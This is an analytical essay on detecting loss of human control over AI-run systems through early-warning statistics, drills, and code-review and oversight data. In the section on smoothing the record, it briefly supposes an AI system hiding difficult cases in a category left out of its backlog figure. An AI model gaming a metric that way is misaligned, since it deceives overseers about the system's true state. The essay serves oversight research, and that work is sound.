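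The choice of variable matters in other systems too. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) calculated variance and autocorrelation for five variables in a model of cloud cover that has a tipping point. Variance rose in only one, and autocorrelation rose in none.

Even delegation gives a modest signal. Its recovery time grows about 3.3-fold between K = 0.5 and K = 0.85, where the simulated collapse occurs. By the formula in the previous section, its autocorrelation between measurements one time unit apart would rise from 0.78 to 0.93. This is only approximate, because delegation cannot fall below zero and so fluctuates in only one direction. Over the same range of K, delegation at the saddle falls from 0.28 to 0.09, so a much smaller disturbance can tip the system.

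Recovery from small disturbances also reveals little about social pressure. The strength of that pressure, δ, does not appear in either eigenvalue, because its effect depends on the square of delegation and almost vanishes when delegation is low. With the baseline settings and skill at its full level, delegation subsides only if it is below 1 − K. At K = 0.85, a rise to 10 per cent subsides at less than a third of the rate that the eigenvalue implies, and a rise to 16 per cent keeps growing. Anyone who judged the system's stability by timing its recovery from very small disturbances would therefore overestimate it.

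### The simulated threshold

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people who learn, forget and delegate with some randomness, running 200 steps and 50 repetitions at each level of AI capability, K. Average skill at the end stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. They place the threshold near 0.85, where skill falls most steeply, because random fluctuations carry people past the unstable point before K reaches 1. If so, the collapse is largely noise-induced, and the slowing that the theory predicts close to K = 1 comes too late to be useful as a warning.

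Another explanation is the starting point. The simulated people begin with skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. In the two equations without noise, delegation grows immediately from that point if K is above 0.7, and at K = 0.85 the outcome is complete dependency. Yet Park and colleagues report that runs starting with skill of 0.95 and delegation of 0.02 stay near full skill at every K below 1. The comparison is not exact, because the simulations also include a setting for the range of tasks AI can do, which the equations lack. Still, the threshold near 0.85 seems to depend at least partly on how much people delegate when a simulation begins.

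The simulations do not test whether an early warning would appear, because they hold K fixed and start well away from the stable state. A better test would start near full skill, raise K slowly, and record skill and delegation throughout.

The model also has no stable state that resembles an AI-run system under human control. With the baseline settings and K of at least 0.5, once delegation exceeds one half it keeps growing, however skilled people are. In the model, a company in which AI makes most routine decisions would therefore already be moving towards complete dependency. Evidence from aviation suggests that this is too pessimistic. According to studies that Park and colleagues cite, airline pilots fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight and have kept their manual skills well, although 38 to 44 per cent failed basic tests of situational awareness.

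### How hard it is to regain skill

Park and colleagues describe dependency as practically irreversible. They estimate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time units to reach a skill of 0.5, even with AI switched off, but their own learning equation gives about 92. The higher figure comes from the very slow pace of learning at the start, but learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere, the paper also contradicts the higher figure by giving a recovery time of 77.8 for the same value of ε.

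In the model, dependency lasts mainly because people keep delegating. The point of no return depends less on how fast people can learn than on whether anyone can switch the AI off, or keep enough work away from it, for long enough. This may be much harder for real organisations, because the model leaves out what it would take to keep a hospital or a bank running while its staff relearn their jobs.

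Forced practice strengthens the restoring feedback. At K = 0.9, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI raised final skill by 92 per cent, from 0.159 to 0.305, which is still less than a third of full skill. Only a requirement of 40 per cent brought skill above one half, to 0.528. AI failures also helped, because they made people practise. When AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, skill was 0.346, compared with 0.127 with no failures.

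### How well the model fits the evidence

Park and colleagues concede that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the existence of two stable states or a threshold. They estimated these rates from studies of people who used AI, satellite navigation or autopilots. In one, students who had used the AI model GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17 per cent lower than a control group on an exam without it. In another, after 12 weeks of using AI, 19 endoscopists found 21 per cent fewer precancerous growths without it. Park and colleagues converted such losses into rates using the formula for simple exponential decay, which has no tipping point. The results are equally consistent with skill declining smoothly and recovering fully.

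Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The skill equation reproduces 102 scores closely with three parameters (R² = 0.946). Two rival models without a threshold fit slightly better, but they use 16 and 30 parameters, and the skill equation does better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. Park and colleagues did not use their second equation in this test. They replaced delegation with each country's internet adoption, so the test does not show whether delegation keeps growing on its own past a threshold. They acknowledge that the pandemic, changes in curricula and demographic shifts may also have lowered scores.

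Newer results do not settle the matter. The average mathematics score in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, fell by another 9 points to 463 between 2022 and 2025, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Reading fell by about 14 points, while science did not change. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, also from the OECD, reports that 46 per cent of students in these countries used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn by 2025. But mathematics had already fallen by a record 15 points between 2018 and 2022 (OECD, *International launch of PISA 2025*, 2026), before chatbots became popular. AI use alone would also not easily explain why science scores stayed the same.

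The OECD (2026) also reports in its summary of the results that students who did not use AI to draft their written assignments scored higher than those who did. This is consistent with a loss of skill, but weaker students may also be more inclined to let AI write for them.

AI capability is even harder to measure. Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score on each of four tests (general knowledge, short programming tasks, the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam) by human experts' score, cap each ratio at 1, and average them. This gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, both in March 2023, and 0.94 for GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4's bar exam result is disputed, and a lower estimate would reduce its average to 0.83. By this measure, AI passed the simulated threshold in 2023 or 2024.

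Passing an exam is a weak proxy for doing a job, as Park and colleagues recognise when they call the ratios upper bounds. An average also hides large differences. GPT-4 matched experts on the medical exam but reached only 0.67 on programming. Because of the cap, the measure cannot show whether K has gone above 1, the point where the model's full-skill state disappears. A hospital or bank using the model would have to estimate K for its own tasks. If K is already high there, the institution may have no record from a stable period to compare with later fluctuations.

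### Resistance as a restoring feedback

In the model, people take work back from AI only because they do it better. They do not strike, sue, vote or refuse. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička finds the same omission in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. In his view, both include only feedback that worsens the loss of influence, and depict societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

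Jedlička expects opposition because earlier technologies provoked it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers bargained and went on strike for rules on AI in 2023. He adds that many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than those earlier groups. He also draws on reactance theory in psychology, which holds that people who feel they are losing a freedom become motivated to restore it.

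The objection matters for early warning because resistance is one of the restoring feedbacks whose weakening an indicator would measure. If nothing opposes the transfer of decisions to AI, the process is a steady drift with no recovery to slow down, but there may be an equilibrium if people push back, and it then makes sense to ask how quickly the system returns to it.

Park and colleagues' second equation can illustrate this with one more term, −ρD(1 − D), where ρ is the strength of resistance. Near full skill, excess delegation then subsides at the rate

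γ(1 − K) + ρ

When AI is as good as the best people (K = 1), this rate equals the resistance, ρ. The recovery time is then 20 time units if ρ is 0.05, and 100 if ρ has fallen to 0.01. The full-skill state now stays stable until K reaches 1 + ρ/γ, which is 1.1 for the stronger resistance. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect ρ to fall, which is that strikes lose their force once AI can do the strikers' work. In the benefits agency, the warning sign would be that claimants and their lawyers take longer and longer to get the same kind of error reversed.

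Jedlička's evidence shows that resistance occurs, but not that it is strong enough to restore anything. He grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. People whose income depends on AI may form a bloc to defend it, creating a reinforcing feedback. Societies have often corrected their course after adopting a new technology, but he warns against survivorship bias and sees no assurance that they would do so with AI that is smarter than people.

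Jedlička's account also suggests that resistance may not grow in proportion to each small loss of control. He thinks gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it, and notes that revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them. If people tolerate many small losses and then revolt, the time an agency takes to reverse one wrong decision is weak evidence of how they would respond to losing control of the agency altogether.

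## What to measure in an AI-run system

To calculate an early-warning indicator, an analyst needs repeated measurements of a variable that returns to a baseline after a disturbance and responds when the restoring feedback weakens. The variable must be recorded often enough for the analyst to follow its return to the baseline.

In the imaginary benefits agency, caseworkers provide the restoring feedback by overruling wrongful refusals. The time it takes to correct a wrongful refusal is a useful variable to measure because it depends directly on the caseworkers. The number of claims the agency decides each week is a poor one, because it depends mostly on the software and could stay constant after the last experienced caseworker had left.

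Recovery time can be measured only for a variable that has a baseline to return to. AI's share of decisions has no baseline at a bank that hands over a little more of its lending to AI every year.

How often to measure depends on how fast the system recovers. Suppose that a disturbance at the agency shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in two weeks, and that a few years later this takes eight weeks. The lag-1 autocorrelation, e^(−kΔt), rises from 0.61 to 0.88 for weekly measurements, but only from about zero to 0.20 for quarterly ones, and it stays near zero for annual ones. The variance of annual measurements would still rise, but the agency would need decades of them to detect the rise.

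### Levels and trends

Kulveit and colleagues list measures of human influence for each part of society. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, they would compare how much popular content people and AI create, and track how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. Their political measures include how complex legislation is, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and how much democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

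Most of these measure a level or a trend. If AI's share of major decisions rises from 40 to 60 per cent, people have handed over more decisions, but the figure does not show whether they could take any back. When the AI fails at a company with a 60 per cent share, managers might take over within an hour, or nobody may remember how.

The share also depends on which decisions one counts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's AI programming tool. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

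Labour's share of GDP at least has a baseline, since according to Kulveit and colleagues it has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. But it would change late in a loss of control, because a company can stop understanding its software long before it cuts its wage bill.

Some of these measures could be adapted to track recovery. A company could time how long its managers take to restore normal service after an AI outage, or how long a wrong payment by an AI system goes unnoticed. A government could time how long an agency's software takes to comply with a court ruling. Unlike elections, rulings happen often enough to form a time series.

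### Three measures of recovery

Three variables come closer to what the theory requires. They are proposals, and it is an open question whether any of them lengthens before people lose control of a real system.

**Time to reverse a wrong automated decision.** Measurement should start when the software makes the decision, because starting at the first complaint would leave out the time before anyone noticed the error. The total is the time taken to notice the error, correct its cause and reverse its effects, which correspond to the three parts of human control. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a related proposal by Chan and colleagues for AI developers to record how long it takes to discover defects of each severity.

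**Backlog of unreviewed cases after a surge.** If caseworkers can review 500 cases a week and 400 arrive, they clear a surge of 300 extra cases in three weeks. If staff departures cut their capacity to 420, the same surge takes 15 weeks to clear. The agency has then lost most of its spare capacity, but the slower recovery is not evidence of a second stable state, because any queue clears more slowly as arrivals approach capacity. The backlog must include every case that no person has examined. Otherwise, approving cases in bulk would look like a fast recovery.

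**Time for override rates to return to normal.** After a faulty update, caseworkers overrule the software more often. The rate falls again when engineers fix the fault, but also if caseworkers get tired of objecting. A quick return to normal is therefore a good sign only if tests show that caseworkers still catch errors.

### Existing records and drills

Organisations already have many records of approvals, overrides and complaints, which may go back years. But these records contain only the errors that somebody noticed, and the disturbances in them vary in size. A drill is a small, deliberate disturbance with a known size and starting time, so auditors can also count the errors that everybody missed.

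A high approval rate in existing records does not show whether people are checking an AI's requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all the requests may be harmless, or users may have stopped reading them. To find out, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

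Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, so people may do better in real work. The test measured detection but not recovery. The company could measure recovery by planting more commands after a break and timing how long people's vigilance takes to return.

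Chatbot experiments have used a similar method. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot set up to give some wrong answers. When it was wrong, participants who consulted it scored 15 percentage points below people without AI, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Paying participants for accuracy and giving them immediate feedback made them override wrong answers more often but did not eliminate the effect.

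*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests for real workplaces. The organisation would give reviewers proposals that contain a material error, and block the proposed action before it had any consequences. The paper also recommends recording how long reviewers take to approve a proposal and how often they edit or reject one.

Results from different drills are comparable only if the task stays the same. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40 and 67 per cent of the requests in which an AI agent overstepped its task, depending on how the permission system worked. Part of the difference may be because participants saw different requests under different systems. An agency that redesigned its review screen halfway through a series of drills could mistake the effect of the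 redesign for a change in how well its staff review requests.

### A drill in a benefits agency

Suppose the agency's software decides 10,000 claims a week and caseworkers check one refusal in five. Once a month, on a random date, outside auditors add 50 fictitious claims and a faulty rule that makes the software refuse all of them for the same reason, for instance because it counts a child's disability allowance as the parent's income. The rule affects only the fictitious claims, so no real claimant loses money. This disturbance simulates a faulty update, and about ten of the refusals should reach a caseworker.

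The auditors time three stages. The figures below are invented averages for a year of drills.

| Stage | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days until a caseworker notices the pattern | 3 | 7 | 30 |
| Further days until engineers correct the rule | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Further days until staff reverse all 50 refusals | 7 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 14 | 21 | 56 |

The total time has quadrupled, mostly because noticing takes longer. The engineers are almost as fast as before, so the agency should rebuild its caseworkers' ability to judge claims. Ordinary performance figures might show none of this, because the software still decides 10,000 claims a week and may make no more real mistakes than before.

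Results from single drills would vary around these averages because some mistakes are harder to spot. Independent experts could grade the mistakes for difficulty beforehand so that the auditors could use the same mix of difficulty every quarter. Between drills, the agency would record its backlog and override rate every week. By the third year, monthly drills would overlap, so the auditors would have to use different branches or run drills less often.

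If the auditors end a drill after 90 days and no one has noticed the fault, they should record the result as "more than 90 days". Leaving out these results would remove the slowest recoveries from the average, which could then improve just as the agency was losing control.

Small drills can also make a system look more stable than it is, as in the model of skill and delegation, so once a year the agency could switch off the AI for one type of claim for a day. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring how long it takes until a person acknowledges such a handover, how long it takes until that person is in competent control, and what the system does during the delay.

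Because drills also give staff practice, the results would be too favourable a guide to branches that never hold them.

### How automation hides the decline

A good automatic controller can hold the visible outcome steady while the margin behind it shrinks. Let y be the gap between the agency's rate of wrong decisions and its usual level. Caseworkers' corrections close this gap at the rate k, and automatic checks add a further rate g:

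dy/dt = −(k + g) y + σ ξ(t)

Suppose caseworkers leave and k falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while engineers strengthen the automatic checks so that g rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The sum is still 2, so neither the variance nor the autocorrelation of the outcome changes. But the automatic correction at any moment is g times y, so its standard deviation triples. With σ = 0.1, it rises from 0.025 to 0.075, while the standard deviation of the outcome stays at 0.05.

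If k falls to zero and g rises to 2, the outcome still looks the same, even though people no longer contribute to the recovery. If the checks cannot get any stronger, the outcome starts to recover more slowly only when k falls below zero, where errors would multiply without the checks. People have already lost their own ability to correct the system by then.

The agency should therefore measure the corrective effort as well as the result. It could count automatic corrections, overtime hours and cases per reviewer. An analyst should examine both the size of the correction and its autocorrelation. In this simple model only the size changes, but in the drone experiments the autocorrelation of the rotor speeds rose while the drone held its course. A drill in which the automatic checks ignore the fictitious claims would measure k directly.

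A software company provides the closest real example. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

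The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that the company accepted stayed almost flat, and the share it later undid fell slightly, so anyone who tracked only these two results would have missed the shift from human to automated review.

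The data do not show that the company was losing control. Automated reviewers may catch as many faults as people do, and He and colleagues read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they say their measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. They also found that the queue for reviews with comments never returned to its earlier speed. This was not a failure to recover, because the extra work was permanent rather than a passing disturbance.

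### How people smooth the record

When managers judge staff on steadiness, the staff have reasons to produce steady figures. A supervisor who has to keep the backlog under a weekly limit can approve the remaining cases in bulk on Friday afternoon. An AI system with the same target might move difficult cases to a category that isn't counted in the backlog.

Figures can also improve misleadingly without anyone intending to deceive. Late in the study period, the software company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues report that this shortened the measured delay in human review for many pull requests, because the work bypassed human reviewers.

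Smoothing does not always happen, however. The company had publicly announced its target and could easily have reached it by splitting the work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

Unannounced drills are a partial remedy because staff cannot prepare for a particular date. But experienced staff may recognise fictitious claims that look odd, and anyone who finds one may warn colleagues. If bonuses depend on the results, staff will have the same reasons to improve appearances. Bodkin and colleagues propose related safeguards for audits in which AI developers must explain their work without AI assistance. Independent auditors would discount rehearsed answers and look for evidence that the developers understood the work when they approved it. The audits would also measure recovery, the time a team takes to remedy a gap in its understanding.

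### Data from 2025 and 2026

Software development has the best records of human oversight of AI, but they cover only a short period. Bodkin and colleagues examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter in open-source projects by AI developers and other large organisations. By mid-2026, human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for code with traceable use of AI, and to 46 per cent for other code.

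This could have happened even if reviewers were as diligent as before, because the amount of code from regular contributors grew by a median of 183 per cent. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35 per cent of its earlier level. At the company He and colleagues studied, too, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Both results are consistent with a fixed amount of human attention spread over more work. Bodkin and colleagues caution that stable figures do not prove good understanding, nor do changes prove bad understanding.

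Measures of oversight can also move in opposite directions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it act without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with watching and intervening. Someone who recorded only approvals would conclude that they had stopped supervising. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

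Outside software, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that users of the chatbot Claude were ceding their judgement to it, for example by sending its drafts unedited. In a sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, such signs became more common from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs or regretted what they had done rose that summer and then fell. An analyst would want to time a rise and fall like this, but it happened only once, and the mix of people who chose to rate conversations may also have changed.

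| Source | What it measures | Length and frequency |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Human review of code at one company | 28 months, monthly |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Human comments on code in open-source projects | Four quarters: the first of 2024, then three from late 2025 to mid-2026 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that chatbot users cede their judgement | About a year, monthly |
| Anthropic | Interventions by its own staff | August to December 2025, first and last values |
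| Anthropic | People's share of decisions in coding sessions | One average for seven months |
| Anthropic | Detection of planted dangerous commands | One test |

None of these sources reports a recovery time. The longest regular series, from He and colleagues, has 28 monthly values, which is few for calculating an early-warning indicator. Their data include the time of each review, so a researcher with access could measure how quickly reviewers catch up after a busy week. The company's data are private, but other employers that use similar software have similar records.

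Some governments publish registers of the algorithms their public services use, but these describe formal arrangements. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses a register entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide on benefits. According to the entry, the tool never decides automatically and the caseworker has the final say. The paper warns that caseworkers may rely on the tool too heavily, in which case this safeguard fails and people may lose benefits they are entitled to. To detect this, an auditor would need to know how often and how quickly caseworkers overrule the tool.

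*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six systems and judges whether human oversight is merely nominal by how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations. But a low rejection rate can mean that the recommendations are good. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that workers consulted an algorithm in at least 73 per cent of decisions. Giving them access to it reduced children's later hospital admissions for conditions associated with maltreatment. Frequent use of an algorithm is therefore compatible with effective human judgement. An agency that wants to know whether its staff could still correct a serious error would have to test them.

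## How to calculate an indicator and test whether its rise is real

An analyst with a suitable record, such as the weekly backlog of the imaginary benefits agency, first removes the trend. The analyst then moves a window along what remains and calculates the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation at each position. The next step is to measure how steadily these rise and compare the result with simulated series that have no approaching transition. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) demonstrated this procedure on a simulated pasture in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*. They raised the grazing rate over 1,000 time steps, and the vegetation collapsed at about step 970.

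The measurements must be evenly spaced in time. If the agency missed some weeks, an analyst could interpolate the missing values, but this puts each one between its neighbours and so tends to raise the autocorrelation.

The method of recording must also stay the same, because *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* points out that a change of instrument can bias both indicators. Suppose the true backlog has an autocorrelation of 0.61, and clerical errors add as much variance as the real fluctuations do. The recorded autocorrelation is then only about 0.31. If new software eliminates the errors, the recorded autocorrelation doubles to 0.61, although the agency is no less stable than before.

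### Removing the trend

A trend in the data can by itself raise both variance and autocorrelation, the two warning signs. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated 12 curves of growth and decay, each with two kinds of noise. None of these systems could tip, but both signs rose in 11 of the 24 combinations.

One of the curves, which rises from 0 to 1 with the square of time over 10,000 steps, shows why. It has memoryless noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the first window of 500 steps the curve is almost flat, so the standard deviation is 0.01 and the autocorrelation is near zero. In the last window the curve climbs by about 0.1, so measurements are low at the start of the window and high at the end. This raises the standard deviation to about 0.03 and the autocorrelation to about 0.89.

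Jäger and Füllsack's claim that whole classes of systems always show warning signals holds only for the raw data. They tried three methods of removing the trend, and each eliminated every false signal, while rescaling the data eliminated none. In the record of global surface temperature, both indicators also rose until Jäger and Füllsack removed the trend. Records of AI-run systems often contain strong growth, like the tripling of pull requests at the software company in the previous section, so an analyst who doesn't remove the trend should expect false alarms.

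The usual way to remove the trend is Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The analyst subtracts the smooth curve and keeps the remainder. The bandwidth sets how many neighbours count. If it is too wide, some of the trend stays in the remainder, which then lies above or below zero for long stretches. If it is too narrow, the curve follows the fluctuations, and subtracting it removes the signal. At some narrow bandwidths, the standard deviation in the simulated pasture appeared to fall as the collapse approached. If the agency needs eight weeks to recover from a disturbance, smoothing over four weeks would treat most of the recovery as trend.

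Subtracting each measurement from the next also removes a steady trend, but it halves the rise in autocorrelation. An autocorrelation of *a* becomes −(1 − *a*)/2, so a rise from 0.37 to 0.61 becomes a rise from about −0.32 to −0.20.

Systems with regular cycles need different treatment. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, modelled a system that jumps between two states twice per cycle until a jump fails to happen. They removed the trend from each stretch between jumps separately and calculated the indicators for each cycle. The timing of the jumps within the cycle gave a stronger warning than variance or autocorrelation. An agency with a surge of claims every January could similarly record the date each year when its backlog returns to normal.

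### Choosing the window

A moving window contains a fixed number of recent measurements and usually advances one measurement at a time. Dakos and colleagues made theirs half as long as the record. A long window gives precise estimates but mixes old conditions with new ones. With a 104-week window, the estimate describes the agency as it was, on average, a year ago. A short window is more up to date, but its estimates fluctuate even when nothing has changed.

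The size of these chance errors determines how much data an analyst needs. For n measurements, the standard error of the autocorrelation is about

√((1 − a²) / n)

In the fold equation, the autocorrelation rose from 0.37 to 0.61 when the recovery rate halved. With 50 measurements in each of two separate windows, the standard errors are 0.13 and 0.11. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.17. The rise of 0.24 is 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a rise that large about one time in twelve. With 200 measurements per window, the same rise is 2.8 standard errors.

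For the rise to reach two standard errors, a common minimum, each window needs about 104 measurements, so the agency would need four years of weekly data for its two windows. The software company's 28 monthly values would give two windows of 14, in which the same rise would be 0.7 standard errors.

Variance is no easier to measure. Its standard error, as a fraction of the variance itself, is about

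√(2(1 + a²) / (n(1 − a²)))

With 50 measurements, the standard error of the estimated variance is 23 per cent of the variance when the lag-1 autocorrelation, a, is 0.37, 30 per cent when a is 0.61, and 62 per cent when a is 0.90, so the estimate becomes less precise as the threshold approaches. When the recovery rate halves, the variance doubles, but that increase is only 1.6 times the standard error of the difference between the two estimates. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* gives 30 to 50 observations as the minimum for a window, which is enough to calculate the indicators but too few to detect a halving of the recovery rate reliably.

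If conditions change quickly, a window long enough to give a precise estimate will cover the whole change. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, suggest comparing many parts of a system at one moment instead. In their model, this gave reliable warnings under rapid change when neighbouring parts influenced each other only weakly, but the signal disappeared when the influence was strong. An agency with 200 branches could compare how far each one's correction time departs from its usual level. But if every branch runs the same software, one faulty update could disturb them all, and they would no longer count as 200 separate observations.

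### Measuring the rise and comparing it with chance

Kendall's tau measures how consistently an indicator rises. The analyst compares every pair of values, counts the pairs in which the later value is higher, subtracts the number in which it is lower, and divides by the total number of pairs. The values 0.40, 0.50, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70 form ten pairs, nine rising and one falling, so tau is 0.8. Tau ranges from −1, when the indicator falls at every step, to 1, when it rises at every step. It doesn't depend on the size of the rise, so an indicator that rises at every step but only from 0.40 to 0.44 also has a tau of 1.

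A high tau is weaker evidence of a real rise than it seems, because neighbouring windows share almost all their data. With 208 weekly measurements and a window of 104, the indicator has 105 values, but only the first and last windows have no data in common. One unusual month affects dozens of values, so the indicator can drift upwards for a long time by chance. Standard significance tests assume independent values, so they exaggerate the evidence.

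Dakos and colleagues avoided this problem by simulation. They fitted a model with constant coefficients to the detrended record, so that it had the same memory as the pasture but no loss of stability. They then generated 1,000 series of the same length and calculated tau for each. In the pasture, tau for autocorrelation was 0.94, and at most one simulated series in 1,000 matched it. About 7 per cent of the simulated series matched the pasture's rise in standard deviation, so one of the two main indicators missed the customary 5 per cent limit, even with 970 measurements from a system that was certain to collapse.

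An analyst can also generate the comparison series by splitting the record into waves of different frequencies and shifting each by a random amount, which preserves the autocorrelation, or by reassembling the record from randomly chosen blocks. Du Plessis and colleagues report that the first method can be unsuitable when the record has gaps, and that a model in which each value depends on the previous two may work better. If the simulated series differ from the record in their average variance or autocorrelation, the analyst has chosen the wrong model.

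The analyst should then repeat the calculation with other settings. In the pasture, autocorrelation rose significantly for every combination of bandwidth and window length, with windows from a quarter to three quarters of the record. A rise that appears with only a few settings is probably an accident of those settings. Trying many combinations and reporting the best one is worse than trying only one, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. It is somewhat lower for tests on the same record, because they overlap. A rule that triggers action should therefore fix the settings in advance.

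It should also specify the direction in which the indicator is expected to change. Autocorrelation falls before some transitions, as it did in clusters of chick heart cells before their rhythm changed. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes models in which the range of safe states shrinks while recovery gets faster, so variance also falls.

### False alarms that remain

The autocorrelation can show whether stronger disturbances alone have raised the variance. First estimate the recovery rate from the autocorrelation a and the time between measurements Δt, using k = −ln(a)/Δt. Then calculate the noise σ from σ² = 2k × variance. Suppose the variance has doubled from 0.0025 to 0.005, with measurements every 0.5 units of time. If the autocorrelation has risen from 0.37 to 0.61, the recovery rate has halved and the noise is still 0.1. If the autocorrelation is still 0.37,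 the recovery rate is unchanged and the noise has grown to 0.14. The agency could check whether disturbances have grown by counting faulty updates and surges in claims.

Disturbances that persist are harder to detect. Let b be the correlation between one week's disturbance and the next. The autocorrelation of the record is then

(a + b) / (1 + ab)

where a is the value it would have with memoryless disturbances. If a stays at 0.37 and b rises from zero to 0.31, perhaps because the supplier's faulty updates start to come in clusters, the autocorrelation rises to 0.61. The variance also rises, by about 26 per cent, if the disturbances are no larger than before. Both indicators then give the same false alarm.

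Du Plessis and colleagues describe methods that estimate a and b separately. But swapping a and b changes neither the formula nor any other correlation in the record, so auditors cannot tell from the data alone which number belongs to the agency and which to its disturbances. They can find out by running a drill, because they choose the disturbance and know when it ends.

### Records that ended in collapse

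Researchers often test indicators on historical records that ended in a collapse. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) used simulations to show that this makes the indicators look better than they are. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence if a defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent, given the evidence. In a Californian trial, the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. Several innocent people in a city of millions may still match, and the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968.

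Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so no threshold was approaching, but 266 populations collapsed by chance. They then calculated tau for variance and autocorrelation over the 500 measurements before each collapse. Both indicators were more likely to rise in these populations than in runs of the same model that were not selected for collapse, and many of the collapsed populations showed what looked like a strong warning.

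A stable population can collapse by chance only if it suffers a run of losses in quick succession. During the run, each measurement is close to the one before and far from the average, which raises both indicators in the last few windows. Cutting off the end of the record would remove this false signal, but nobody knows exactly where to cut, and if the system really was approaching a threshold, the cut could remove a real signal.

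In these cases, the populations still tended strongly to return to their normal size when the warning came, and most populations in that state recover. The warnings therefore don't count as successes, even though the populations did collapse. Studying only collapses shows how often a signal came first, but a decision-maker needs to know how often signals are followed by a collapse, which also depends on how rare collapses are.

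Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching fold to the 266 records. The model gave no false alarms, though they caution that such models can still be affected by the bias. Repeated experiments avoid this bias because researchers keep the runs in which nothing happened. Anyone who tests an indicator on well-known failures of automated systems would need equally detailed records from similar organisations that did not fail.

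### Combining indicators

A composite indicator combines several signs into one number. The simplest version divides each rise by its standard error and combines the results. In the example with 50 measurements per window, autocorrelation rose by 1.4 standard errors and variance by 1.6. If their errors were independent, the combined rise would be 2.1 standard errors. But because both are calculated from the same fluctuations, their errors have a correlation of about 0.6. This reduces the combined rise to 1.7, only slightly more than for variance alone, so combining indicators is a poor substitute for collecting more data.

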